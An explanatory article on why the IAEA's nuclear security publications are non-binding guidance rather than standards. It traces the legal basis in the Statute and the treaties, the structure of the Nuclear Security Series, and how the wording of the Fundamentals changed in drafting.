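# Why IAEA nuclear security documents are non-binding guidance rather than standards

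## What does the IAEA publish on nuclear security, and whom does it bind?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization based in Vienna. Its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force in 1957. The agency's stated aim is to widen the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world". It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, sends inspectors to check that states do not turn civilian material into weapons, and publishes standards on preventing accidents. Since 1972 it has also advised governments on protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage.

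The IAEA calls its publications on accidents "standards" and its publications on theft and sabotage "guidance". The guidance binds no state, although a government that disregards it may still be breaking a treaty or a Security Council resolution on the same subject.

### Safety, security and safeguards

The agency's work on nuclear risks falls into three fields, and all three meet at an ordinary nuclear power plant.

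Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and protecting people from radiation, whatever the cause of the failure. The plant's diesel generators are part of nuclear safety because they keep the cooling pumps running when a storm brings down the power lines.

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other deliberate unauthorized acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material. Security measures include the fence around the generator building and the background check on the technician who holds the key. Much of this work is called physical protection, an older and narrower term that covers guards, barriers, sensors, access rules and response forces.

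Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. At the plant, inspectors count the spent fuel assemblies in the storage pool and leave cameras running between visits, because spent fuel contains plutonium.

Security and safeguards both concern missing material, but they guard against different actors. The IAEA describes the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion from peaceful activities, and the potential diverter is the state itself. In physical protection, the state guards against outsiders and its own disloyal employees. An inspector who finds every fuel assembly in its place therefore learns very little about whether the guards could have stopped a raid.

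Safety and security both aim to protect people and the environment from radiation, but they can conflict. A safety engineer wants doors that staff can open quickly in a fire, while a security officer wants those doors locked. The IAEA acknowledges in its introduction to the *Nuclear Security Series* that a measure meant to improve one can harm the other, and asks states to plan the two together.

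### The Nuclear Security Series

Since 2006 the IAEA has issued its security publications in a single numbered collection, the Nuclear Security Series. The IAEA describes the contents as "non-binding international consensus guidance on all aspects of nuclear security". The series runs to more than 40 publications, and its main readers are national regulators, though police, customs and intelligence services use it too. It has four tiers:

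- Nuclear Security Fundamentals state what a country's protective arrangements are for and which elements they cannot do without. This tier holds one document, No. 20 in the series, the IAEA's *Objective and Essential Elements of a State’s Nuclear Security Regime* (2013).
- Recommendations set out the measures that states should take. There are three: No. 13 on nuclear material and nuclear facilities, No. 14 on other radioactive material (a hospital's radiation sources, for instance), and No. 15 on material that has escaped regulatory control or was never under it.
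- Implementing Guides explain how a state could carry out the Recommendations. One of them, No. 27-G, the IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, covers the application of No. 13.
- Technical Guidance deals with particular methods. No. 40-T, for example, is a handbook on designing physical protection systems.

The second tier includes the best-known text in the field, the recommendations on physical protection that the IAEA issued in 1975 as information circular INFCIRC/225. It revised them in 1977, 1989, 1993 and 1999, and Revision 5, published in 2011, is also No. 13 in the Nuclear Security Series. Lackner (2025) writes in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, that governments give this document more weight than the rest of the series. Some cite it in their regulations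 and in agreements with other states.

The word "consensus" in the IAEA's description refers to a drafting procedure. The agency's staff write each publication with experts from member states. The Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, a body of government representatives established in 2012, approves the outline and then the draft. Every member state, including those without a seat on the committee, then has 120 days to comment before the committee approves the final text.

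That gives the result some authority and makes it slow to change. In 2019 the IAEA began asking member states whether the Fundamentals and the three Recommendations needed revision. The decision to revise all four came in 2024, and expert drafting meetings began in 2025. The revisions were still under way when the committee met that year. WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025), a summary on the website of a nuclear transport industry body, puts attendance at 74 participants from 49 countries. In the meantime, No. 13 remains dated. Lackner notes that it mentions cyber attack in two paragraphs and never uses the term "computer security".

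### "Shall" and "should"

A treaty binds the states that have consented to it, usually by ratifying it, which means formally accepting its terms. Two such texts cover the protection of nuclear material. States signed the first, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, on 3 March 1980, and it entered into force on 8 February 1987 (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Security*, 2026). Its protection duties covered civilian material in international transport. A diplomatic conference adopted the second, the Amendment to the Convention, on 8 July 2005, and it took effect on 8 May 2016. The Amendment extends the Convention to domestic use, storage and transport, and to sabotage.

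In such a text, the word "shall" marks an obligation. Under Article 2A of the *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Centre for International Law, 2019), each party "shall establish, implement and maintain an appropriate physical protection regime". A party without such a regime violates international law, and the other parties are entitled to object.

Nuclear Security Series publications use "should" in their guidance. The IAEA explains the word in an editorial note to another Implementing Guide, No. 29-G, *Developing Regulations and Associated Administrative Measures for Nuclear Security* (2018). The guidance "is not binding on States", but "should" indicates good practice and an international consensus that states need to take the recommended measure or an equivalent one. The word therefore carries more weight than a suggestion. A state that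 departs from the guidance breaks no law by doing so, though it may have to explain itself to its neighbors or suppliers.

The verb alone doesn't always show whether a rule is binding, though. The Amendment contains twelve Fundamental Principles of physical protection, and ten use "should". They still have legal force, because under Article 2A each party "shall" apply them "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". A rule is binding because of the instrument that contains it and the consent behind that instrument, and a binding rule can still leave a government a great deal of discretion.

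Both treaty texts also apply only to the civilian sector. The Amendment excludes material that a state uses or retains for military purposes, and any facility containing it. Neither text binds a state that has not joined it. In July 2025, in *Marking a Milestone*, the IAEA counted 165 parties to the Convention, of which 138 had joined the Amendment. The other 27 had accepted the duties on international transport but not the later ones on domestic protection.

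The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted on 28 April 2004, is binding without ratification because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which empowers it to impose obligations on every member state. The resolution obliges all states to maintain "appropriate effective physical protection measures" for items related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It defines three terms, but not "appropriate effective". The IAEA's description of the Convention and its Amendment as the only legally binding international undertakings on physical protection is accurate for treaties but leaves out this resolution.

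A recommendation can also become law inside a country, through the national regulator. The IAEA describes a hierarchy that most legal systems share: a constitution, then statutes, then regulations, then advisory guidance. The legislature passes a statute that gives a regulator the power to make rules on nuclear security. The regulator adapts the measures in No. 13 to the country's own assessment of the threat and issues them as regulations. These regulations bind the operator, so a company that wants to run a reactor must show that it meets them before it receives a license. Inspectors check that it continues to meet them, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the license if it does not.

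Under an American rule on nuclear exports, security measures in recipient countries "must provide protection at least comparable to the recommendations" in INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. The rule, as published on the legal reference site FindLaw, also incorporates that document by reference. Most states adopt the recommendations more loosely. Many regulators, particularly in states with advanced nuclear programs, told Lackner that their states follow the spirit of No. 13 but not its exact wording. Some of these states set a result that the operator must achieve and let the operator choose the fences and sensors. No. 13 permits states to do this or to prescribe specific measures.

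### The attacker a state prepares for

How strong a plant's defenses must be depends on the attacker its state expects, and neither the treaties nor the guidance set an absolute level. Under Fundamental Principle G of the Amendment, a state should base its physical protection on its own current evaluation of the threat.

The usual tool for this is the design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a protection system must be able to defeat. Intelligence and police services first assess who might attack and with what means. The responsible authority uses that assessment to write a specification, which might give the number of attackers, their weapons, explosives and vehicles, their skill with computers, and whether they have help from an insider (someone with authorized access to the site). The operator designs the protection system to meet the specification, and the regulator judges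 the design by it.

Much of that judgment depends on time. Suppose the specified attackers would need twelve minutes after the first alarm to cut through two barriers and reach the vault, and the armed response force can arrive in nine. The system then works against that threat. With better explosives, the attackers may need only six minutes, and the same building with the same guards fails. A state that specifies a modest threat can therefore meet all its own requirements and still be an easier target than a neighboring country. Outsiders will have trouble finding this out because states keep these specifications secret, and under Fundamental Principle L they should protect any information whose disclosure could compromise security.

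### Why some material gets the strictest protection

Protection requirements also rise with the attractiveness of the material and the harm that its theft or sabotage could cause. The Amendment calls this a graded approach.

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium come first because they can fuel a nuclear explosive. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The fuel of most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent, and highly enriched uranium contains 20 percent or more. For a terrorist group, the hardest part of building a bomb is making the weapons-usable material, which requires either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a plant to separate plutonium from its spent fuel. Stealing the material would let the group avoid that step.

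Annex II of the Convention sorts material into three categories by type and quantity, and Category I calls for the strictest protection. For material that is unirradiated, or only weakly radioactive after use in a reactor, the thresholds are:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
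| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 10% but under 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above natural but under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

These are small amounts. Two kilograms of plutonium metal would occupy about 100 cubic centimeters, less than half a cup. A typical power plant may hold no Category I material. Its fresh fuel falls in Category III, and the plutonium in its spent fuel is contained in massive assemblies so radioactive that a thief could not safely approach them. Sabotage is the greater worry at such a plant. Category I material is mainly in plants that separate plutonium or make fuel from it, in some research reactors, and in military stocks that the Convention does not cover.

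The Convention's binding rules are more specific for nuclear material in international transport than for material in domestic storage. While two kilograms of civilian plutonium are in storage during an international shipment, Annex I requires every party to provide at least a protected area, access only for people whose trustworthiness the state has checked, and guards in close contact with a response force. Annex I no longer applies once the plutonium reaches a permanent vault in the receiving country. If that country has joined the Amendment, it must have an "appropriate" regime and apply the Fundamental Principles as far as is reasonable and practicable. INFCIRC/225 describes detailed measures for the vault itself, but these are recommendations.

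## Why does the IAEA have safety standards but only security guidance?

The usual explanation for the two labels is that the IAEA's Statute expressly authorizes the agency to set standards for safety but not for security. This is correct but incomplete. Safety standards generally do not bind states either, and the agency has advised on security for more than fifty years despite having no express power to set standards for it.

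### What the Statute authorizes

Article III.A.6 authorizes the agency to set "standards of safety" that protect health and reduce the danger to life and property. The agency must consult the UN bodies concerned, and the standards can cover labor conditions.

Under the same paragraph, the standards apply to the agency's own operations and to any operation that uses materials, equipment, services, facilities or information the agency has supplied or arranged. Elsewhere, they apply only on request. A state can ask the agency to apply them to any of its nuclear activities, and the parties to a bilateral or multilateral arrangement can do the same for operations under it.

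Suppose a country asks the agency for help in obtaining a research reactor and its fuel. Article XI requires the agency's 35-member Board of Governors to consider whether the proposed health and safety standards for handling and storing the material are adequate. If the Board approves the project, the country signs an agreement with the agency. Article XII then allows the agency to require the health and safety measures it has prescribed and to send inspectors to check that the country follows them. If the country fails to correct a violation, the agency can suspend its help and take back the fuel. A country that buys an identical reactor from a commercial vendor, without the agency's involvement, accepts none of these duties.

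Article III.A.6 does not mention security, although the drafters had thought about theft and sabotage. They expected members to make nuclear material available to the agency, which could store it in its own depots and pass it on to countries that needed it. Article IX makes the agency responsible for protecting material in its possession against "unauthorized removal or diversion", sabotage and "forcible seizure". For material that states hold themselves, the Statute has detailed provisions on military use and on health and safety, but none that mention theft or sabotage.

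### Safety standards are voluntary for most states

The IAEA's safety standards, like its security guidance, can be voluntary. In 1995, *International law and nuclear energy*, by three IAEA officials (ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames), described the safety standards as mandatory for nuclear activities that the agency assisted and "recommendatory" for all others.

The officials gave the example of the standards for nuclear power plants. In 1978 the agency issued codes of practice in five areas, including siting, design and operation, and later supplemented them with more than 60 guides. Governments drew on these texts widely when they wrote their own regulations. But the international community was "not yet willing to transform these recommendations into binding standards", wrote the officials, who thus called even the safety texts "recommendations". By contrast, Euratom, the European Atomic Energy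 Community, had made its safety standards mandatory.

The position was the same in 2023, when the Advisory Group on Nuclear Security (AdSec) and the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advise the agency's Director General, published a joint IAEA report, *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*. They wrote that states implement both the safety standards and the security guidance voluntarily, although the agency expects states to use them as a basis for national legislation.

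Some safety standards have become binding because another body adopted them. The IAEA first published its regulations on transporting radioactive material in 1961, and according to ElBaradei and colleagues, international bodies with authority over transport have since made them binding. Plant operators usually encounter both safety standards and security recommendations as rules that the national regulator has adopted and can enforce.

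### What differs in practice

The safety standards still have a firmer legal basis, more demanding language and, in their second tier, approval at a higher political level.

| | Safety standards | Security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in the Statute | Article III.A.6 names "standards of safety" | No article names the security of material held by states |
| Force in projects the IAEA assists | Mandatory under the Statute | Mandatory where the assistance agreement requires it |
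| Force elsewhere | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Second tier | Safety Requirements, written with "shall" | Recommendations, written with "should" |
| Approval of the top tier | Board of Governors | Board of Governors |
| Approval of the second tier | Board of Governors | Deputy Director General for nuclear safety and security |
| Expert committees | Five, plus the Commission on Safety Standards | One |

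In a safety standard, "shall" indicates what a country must do to meet the standard, as in a requirement on emergencies that "arrangements shall be developed". The word does not have the force it has in a treaty, so a country that has neither adopted the standard nor accepted the agency's help is free not to meet it.

The Board's members represent governments, so when the Board approves a set of Safety Requirements, governments have endorsed it in the agency's main decision-making body. The most influential security text, No. 13, needed only the approval of a senior official, acting on the advice of government experts. Lower-level documents don't differ in this way, because neither a Safety Guide nor a security Implementing Guide has to go to the Board.

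Baciu, Stern and Zia, of Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, write in *Establishing a sustainable regulatory framework for the security of radioactive sources* (2020) that the IAEA's safety texts contain "requirements" because they bind the agency in its own operations and bind states in operations it assists. The security texts contain "recommendations" instead.

This reason is unconvincing because the agency's assistance agreements also covered security. ElBaradei and colleagues reported that the IAEA required states receiving its assistance to apply the recommendations on physical protection, even though those recommendations were not binding in themselves. A country with an agency-supplied research reactor therefore had to follow both sets of texts, although only the safety texts used the language of requirements. The safety condition comes from the Statute and the security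 condition only from the agreement, but this legal distinction makes little difference to the country that signs.

### Does the Statute rule out security standards?

On the reading of two IAEA advisory groups, the Statute does not prevent the agency from setting standards on security, so it does not explain why the security documents are called guidance. In a footnote to their joint report, the groups wrote that the Statute's reference to safety standards reflects a broad concept of protecting people from radiation and "does not preclude the IAEA from addressing security". They considered an early debate about whether security belonged in the agency's program "completely resolved" by resolutions of the General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states.

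The footnote gives the opinion of expert advisers, whose views, according to an editorial note, are not necessarily those of the IAEA or its members. It also concerns only permission to work on security, which is different from a power to issue standards on it. A cautious lawyer could therefore accept the footnote and still hold that Article III.A.6 covers only accidents.

Even so, a generous reading of the article would allow rules against sabotage, because a saboteur who disables a reactor's cooling system endangers "life and property" just as a broken pump does. Theft is a harder case, because the harm comes later and perhaps in another country. Governments that wanted security standards but disliked stretching the text could have amended it, although this is difficult because Article XVIII requires a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two thirds of the members.

 

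Habit may also partly explain why the security documents are called guidance. The agency's first text on nuclear security, published in March 1972, was already titled *Recommendations for the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. A group of states drafted its successor, INFCIRC/225, and the agency issued it as an information circular, outside the system that produced the safety standards. The Nuclear Security Series, which began in 2006, kept the vocabulary of these earlier documents.

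The Board established the guidance committee in March 2012 as a standing body of senior experts, according to CNS (2013), a fact sheet from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Later that year, the IAEA (2012) urged states to nominate representatives and so contribute to "internationally agreed nuclear security guidance". It used "guidance" as a settled term and gave no reason for it. The committee's form does not explain the choice of guidance over standards either, because the five safety committees are also standing bodies of senior representatives, open to all member states, according to the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*.

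The 2023 joint report describes both labels but gives no reason for choosing "guidance". The idea that governments preferred the weaker word is therefore an inference, based on the fact that the Statute leaves room for security standards but members have not adopted any.

### How Chernobyl changed safety

Nuclear safety was once as much a national responsibility as security. When governments approved the Statute in 1956, there was no international agreement on nuclear safety, and most governments thought none was needed. According to the IAEA advisory groups, this view prevailed until 1986.

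An earlier accident had shaken it only slightly. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and governments realized that they had no framework for reporting accidents or helping one another. They responded with two documents under the agency's auspices, and both were guidelines. Then, on 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Governments negotiated two treaties within months and two more over the following eleven years:

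- The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months after the explosion.
- The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency followed on 26 February 1987.
- The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996, commits its parties to ensure the safety of civil nuclear power plants on land, through laws, regulation and other measures, and to report on what they have done.
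- The Joint Convention, which covers the safe management of spent fuel and radioactive waste, dates from 1997 and entered into force in 2001.

The two accidents exposed the same gap in reporting and assistance, but only Chernobyl contaminated other countries on a large scale, and only Chernobyl led to treaties. Governments could no longer treat a reactor abroad as another country's concern once its fallout had reached their own farms.

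Even so, none of the four conventions turned the IAEA's safety standards into law, and nine years after Chernobyl, ElBaradei and colleagues still found no general willingness to do so. The Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011 moved governments a little further. In the Vienna Declaration of 2015, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety agreed that national requirements should "take into account" the relevant IAEA standards, which still allows a government to depart from a standard after considering it.

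### Why security had no Chernobyl

The nearest equivalent in security was the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which governments did make law. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. In 2005 states adopted both the Amendment and the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which obliges its parties to make such acts crimes under national law. The IAEA advisers call the resulting legal framework strong but say it has some gaps.

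The Amendment took much longer, entering into force in May 2016, more than fourteen years after the attacks. This was partly because it needed the consent of two thirds of the Convention's parties, while the early notification convention needed the consent of only three states. But the slow pace also suggests that governments felt less urgency than they had in 1986.

One likely reason is that the attackers of 2001 did not strike a nuclear facility, so no government had to explain to its citizens that weak security in a neighboring country had contaminated their land. The danger does cross borders. In the advisers' worst case, thieves take nuclear material from a facility, build a crude explosive device and detonate it far away. But governments have had to imagine that event, whereas they had measured the fallout from Chernobyl.

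A security failure is also easier to hide than a safety failure. Any country downwind can detect a large release of radiation, but other countries can't detect a stolen key or a sleeping guard, and states keep their protective arrangements secret. The IAEA advisers name this secrecy as one reason countries had limited contact with each other on physical protection in the early decades. An attack on a nuclear plant might have led to security equivalents of the 1986 conventions, or it might have made governments more secretive.

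### The proposal for a single series

The idea of ending the division predates the 2023 report. In April 2009, a task force drawn from AdSec and the Commission on Safety Standards began to consider how the two series should fit together. It concluded that safety and security were equally important and that the procedures for reviewing and approving texts should reflect this. It envisaged merging the two series in the long term under a "Commission on Safety and Security Standards".

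The agency has since taken smaller steps, giving security a standing committee and setting up a procedure to check new drafts in each field for conflicts with the other. The merger had not happened by 2023, when the IAEA advisory groups took up the question again and recommended a long-term strategy for "a comprehensive series of international standards for nuclear safety and nuclear security". Such a series would call security documents standards for the first time. The recommendation included no draft or date, and it did not propose making the standards binding.

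The advisers argued mainly for efficiency. Two sets of committees follow separate procedures, and the advisers thought that one common process would probably produce better texts with less effort. They also noted that the agency's separate glossaries define some terms differently, and that governments and experts put more work into the safety standards than into the security guidance, although the two are of equal value.

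Safety and security work also overlap at a plant. Security planners need safety engineers to tell them which equipment failures could release radiation so they can decide which rooms a saboteur must never reach. The overlap is even clearer in computer security, because protecting a digital control system involves much the same work whether the concern is an accident or an attack.

Baciu and colleagues tried to measure how much the agency's safety and security publications overlap on radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and industry. They sorted topics by whether the two fields treated them identically, similarly or differently, or whether only one field covered them. More than 55 percent of the topics addressed to governments were common to both fields, though most of these were similar rather than identical. For example, both fields call for an independent regulator and rely on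 the same national register of sources. Other topics belong to only one field, such as radiation dose limits in safety and checks on employees' trustworthiness in security.

These figures support closer coordination more clearly than they support a merger. The method counts each topic once, regardless of importance, and the study left out nuclear material, whose theft has the most serious consequences. The shared topics also tend to concern institutions, such as regulators, licenses and inspections, while the specific protective measures have less in common.

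The IAEA's advisers themselves saw several difficulties in combining the safety and security series. Safety improves when operators publish their mistakes, but publishing a weakness in a security system can help an attacker. States usually develop security rules without public consultation, and those rules depend on police and intelligence services that have no part in ordinary safety work. The advisers were particularly doubtful about merging the top documents of the two series. The safety document sets out principles, whereas the security document lists essential elements of a national regime. They judged that these elements could not be rewritten as principles and would need a separate text even if the two series shared a set of principles.

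According to WNTI, the government experts on the guidance committee agreed in June 2025 to keep the safety and security frameworks separate but coordinated. The four leading security documents are being revised on that basis. If the new texts last as long as the current ones, the two series will stay separate well into the 2030s.

The IAEA is preparing one joint publication. WNTI (2019) reported that the guidance committee wanted to explore a joint publication with the Commission on Safety Standards on where safety and security meet. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022) set out the plan. Advice on the subject was scattered across many publications, and neither series had a general guide to managing conflicts between safety and security. The new guide would cover nuclear installations, radioactive sources, waste, transport and material outside regulatory control.

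The plan allowed for drafting until mid-2024 and publication in early 2026. In July 2025 the IAEA was still developing the guide, which its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) called "first-of-its-kind". A tracking page from the German nuclear safety organization GRS, *Management of the interfaces between nuclear and radiation safety and nuclear security*, puts the project at step 5 of 14, the drafting stage. The page has no date beyond a 2026 copyright notice, but it gives no sign that the draft has gone to member states for comment.

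The agency intends to publish identical guidance in both series. The text will appear as a Safety Guide in the Safety Standards Series, through which the IAEA establishes its standards, and as an Implementing Guide in the Nuclear Security Series, where it will count as security guidance.

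## What do the Nuclear Security Fundamentals say, and how did their wording change?

If governments turned the security guidance into standards, they would probably start with the Nuclear Security Fundamentals, No. 20 in the series. According to the IAEA, No. 20 and the three Recommendations form the basis of the legal and regulatory framework in many member states. The document is short. Its objective and twelve essential elements fill about eight pages, and definitions take up most of the rest.

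### One objective and twelve elements

The objective is to protect people, their property, society and the environment from the harm that a "nuclear security event" could cause. The IAEA defines such an event as one with implications for nuclear security, but the list of definitions does not include "nuclear security" itself. To meet the objective, each state should build a nuclear security regime made up of laws, institutions to carry them out, and systems to prevent, detect and respond to attacks.

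The twelve elements describe what a regime of this kind contains. They fall into five groups:

- Law and responsibility (Elements 1, 2, 3 and 5). The state accepts responsibility and divides the tasks among its authorities. It gives its regulator legal powers, money and independence from the industry, and it makes theft and sabotage punishable.
- Dealings with other states (Elements 4 and 6). A state answers for material it ships abroad until another state properly takes over. It names a point of contact, warns countries that an attack might affect, and responds to requests for help in recovering stolen material.
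- Judging the risk (Elements 7, 8 and 9). The state keeps its assessments of threats and targets up to date and puts its resources where an attack would do the most harm.
- Detection and response (Elements 10 and 11). Authorities and operators can detect an attack or a loss of material, and they rehearse their plans for dealing with it.
- Upkeep (Element 12). Every organization involved maintains its equipment, trains its people, takes precautions against insiders and sets aside enough money to continue.

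An outsider could easily check some of these elements, such as whether a country has a point of contact or what its criminal code says, since the code is usually public. Most are harder to test because they depend on terms such as "sufficient" resources, "appropriate" penalties and a "robust" security culture. None specifies a number of guards, a response time or a minimum level of attacker that every state must be able to defeat.

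The Fundamentals also avoid mandatory language. They state most of the elements in the present tense, saying that a regime "ensures" or "provides for" something. The sentence introducing the elements says that states "should" apply them "insofar as reasonable and practicable".

### Where the decision stays with the state

The Amendment contains almost the same qualification, but there it limits a legal duty. A treaty party that leaves out one of the Fundamental Principles has to argue that applying it was not reasonable or practicable. Because the Fundamentals are not binding, a state does not have to justify leaving out an essential element in this way.

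Suppose a country has one small research reactor, and its regulator is an office in the ministry that promotes nuclear energy. Element 3 calls for a regulator with "functional and financial independence" from bodies that promote nuclear technology. The government argues that a separate agency for a single reactor is not practicable. Other countries may find this a poor excuse, but the Fundamentals give no one the authority to reject it.

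The introduction is more direct about who decides. Responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with the State", and each state creates a regime "which is appropriate to that State". "Entirely" seems to mean that no foreign government or international body shares the responsibility, since Element 3 places the prime responsibility for security within the country on license holders. Element 3 also calls for verification and sanctions, but the state sets these up to enforce its own rules, and none of the twelve elements calls for a government to let foreigners check the result.

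The Fundamentals are also limited in scope. For material under regulatory control, they cover only civil uses, though states may choose to extend them further. A navy's stock of highly enriched uranium is therefore excluded by default. The civil limit does not apply to material out of regulatory control, so on a plain reading the Fundamentals would cover the same uranium if it were stolen.

A standard gives an assessor criteria to measure against, but the Fundamentals usually leave those criteria to the state being assessed. No single phrase in the Fundamentals disqualifies them as a standard, and neither does their voluntary status, since most states are also free to decide whether to apply the safety standards.

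### How the text was drafted

Much of this language came from a long negotiation, and the final title replaced an earlier one. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *ＩＡＥＡにおける検討中の核物質防護関連の主な指針類*, a list of planned IAEA guidance that an advisory panel received in 2007, gives the top document's title as "Nuclear Security Objectives and Fundamental Principles". By 2010 the principles had become "essential elements", possibly because "Fundamental Principles" was already the name of the twelve principles of 2001.

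The IAEA held two technical meetings in Vienna, open to all member states, in November 2009 and August–September 2010. After the second meeting, it sent the draft Fundamentals to all member states for the usual 120-day comment period, and a panel of government representatives resolved the comments. The Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, which was three months old and had not considered any earlier document, approved the final text in June 2012. The Board of Governors endorsed it in September 2012, and the IAEA published it in February 2013.

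The IAEA had already issued the second tier, the three Recommendations, in 2011, two years before the Fundamentals they were supposed to apply. This order may help explain why the agency now lists inconsistencies between the two tiers among the problems it wants to fix.

### The draft of September 2010

One draft is still available on the website of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body. The commission filed it with the papers for its security panel's meeting on 30 June 2011. The minutes, Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *原子力防護専門部会（第２１回）議事録* (2011), show that the panel was interested in the draft because it was considering what Japan's own nuclear security policy should contain.

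The IAEA's draft *Fundamentals of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2010) is labelled "Revision 17.04" and dated 13 September 2010, so it almost certainly comes after the second open meeting. It may be the version that the agency sent out for the 120-day comment period, but nothing in the document confirms this.

The objective, the twelve elements and their order are the same as in the final text. So are the phrase "insofar as reasonable and practicable" and the limit to civil material. Governments had settled the most important reservations by September 2010 at the latest. The later changes are smaller, and they do not all point the same way:

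| Passage | Draft of September 2010 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction: responsibility for nuclear security | "rests with the State" | "rests entirely with the State" |
| Introduction: one state's reliance on others | "depends on" their regimes | "might depend on" their regimes |
| Introduction: design of the regime | No comparable sentence | "appropriate to that State" |
| Introduction: growing need for cooperation | "international co-operation" | "appropriate international cooperation" |
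| Element 3: enforcement | "sanctions and criminal or civil penalties" | "sanctions" |
| Element 5: alleged offenders | "prosecution or extradition" | "prosecution or, as appropriate, extradition" |
| Element 9: choosing what to protect | Attractiveness of targets | Attractiveness and vulnerability of targets |
| Element 11: international emergency systems | "taken into account" | "effective use" |
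| Element 11: alleged offenders | Prosecution | Prosecution or extradition |
| Element 12: routine upkeep | Maintenance and evaluation | Maintenance, training and evaluation |

The changes to the introduction all favor national discretion. In the draft, for example, the sentence on state responsibility was followed by one that began with "However" and described nuclear terrorism as a grave concern of all states, so the common danger qualified national responsibility. The final text drops "However" and puts the two ideas in separate numbered paragraphs, where neither limits the other.

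The change from "depends" to "might depend" also has a more innocent explanation. In the draft, the effectiveness of one state's regime depended on that of regimes elsewhere. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because guards in one country do not become worse at their work when a neighbor neglects its own security. But a neighbor's security does affect whether stolen plutonium reaches terrorists, who could use it anywhere. The final wording improves on the draft by referring to a state's nuclear security in general, not the effectiveness of its regime. Still, "might" understates the danger from plutonium stolen in a neighboring state.

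The drafters narrowed some of the elements' demands and strengthened others. Element 7 of the draft called on a state to assess threats to targets at home or abroad. In the final version, the state has to consider targets abroad only when the threat comes from inside its own territory. Element 12 now requires routine checks on whether security is adequate, and the added text contains the document's only mention of cyber security. Element 6 gained help with nuclear forensics, which means tracing seized material to its source.

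The drafters also removed two sentences about the document itself. One stated that the text reflected "a broad consensus". The other stated that the document would explain how the series related to binding and non-binding international instruments, but the draft contained no such explanation.

These changes altered the political emphasis of a text that the Board was about to endorse, but not anyone's legal position. Both versions are guidance. The word "entirely" appears only in the introduction, and Element 1, which formally states the responsibility, uses the phrase "rests with the State" in both versions.

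### Who asked for the changes?

The dates suggest that governments influenced the changes. Between September 2010 and June 2012, the text went through a round of comments from member states, a panel of their representatives and a committee of their experts. The new wording could have come from any of these stages, and the committee accepted it, even if it didn't write it.

Naming a particular government or group of governments would be guesswork. The agency's own staff could also have suggested "entirely". The Amendment already used the word in its first Fundamental Principle, on the state's responsibility for physical protection, so a careful editor might have copied it from there. The foreword also supports this possibility, because the draft left it blank for the agency's Secretariat to fill in later, and the published version assigns each state "the full responsibility for nuclear security".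 Neither the Amendment nor the foreword accounts for "might depend".

No record has come to light of what individual states proposed when the Fundamentals were negotiated, though such records exist for some other IAEA texts. For example, the record of a 2022 General Conference committee shows that Iran proposed deleting the words "and associated facilities" from a resolution on nuclear security, and that the Netherlands replied that negotiators had already struck a balance.

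### The revision now under way

The IAEA is revising the Fundamentals but has set narrow limits on the work. In June 2019, 21 experts from 14 member states reviewed the text and found it still relevant, although some passages needed updating or clarification. The guidance committee recommended a revision in December 2020 and again in June 2021. Its members then disagreed about how far the revision should go, so the IAEA surveyed member states with 98 open-ended questions and held two meetings in 2022, each with more than 80 participants. At the December meeting, the *Second Meeting of Legal and Technical Experts on the Need for Revision*, participants agreed to focus on "clarity and consistency of the text and the definitions".

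The agency's plan of December 2024 follows that advice. It keeps the publication's objective, leaves the scope broadly unchanged and retains the twelve elements, though drafters may merge or rearrange them and perhaps add new ones. The plan adds a definition of "nuclear security", references to the relevant treaties and codes, and limited material on computer security, insiders, new technologies, the overlap with safety, and maintaining security during a pandemic or natural disaster. It does not propose making the text binding or calling it a standard, and it does not specifically propose changing "entirely" or "might depend".

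The IAEA's August 2024 plan for the revision described the scope as nuclear and other radioactive material and the associated facilities and activities, omitting the 2013 text's phrase "under the jurisdiction of the State". The December version restored the phrase and added that the revision should remain consistent with binding international instruments. As with the earlier draft, the documents do not show who wanted the changes.

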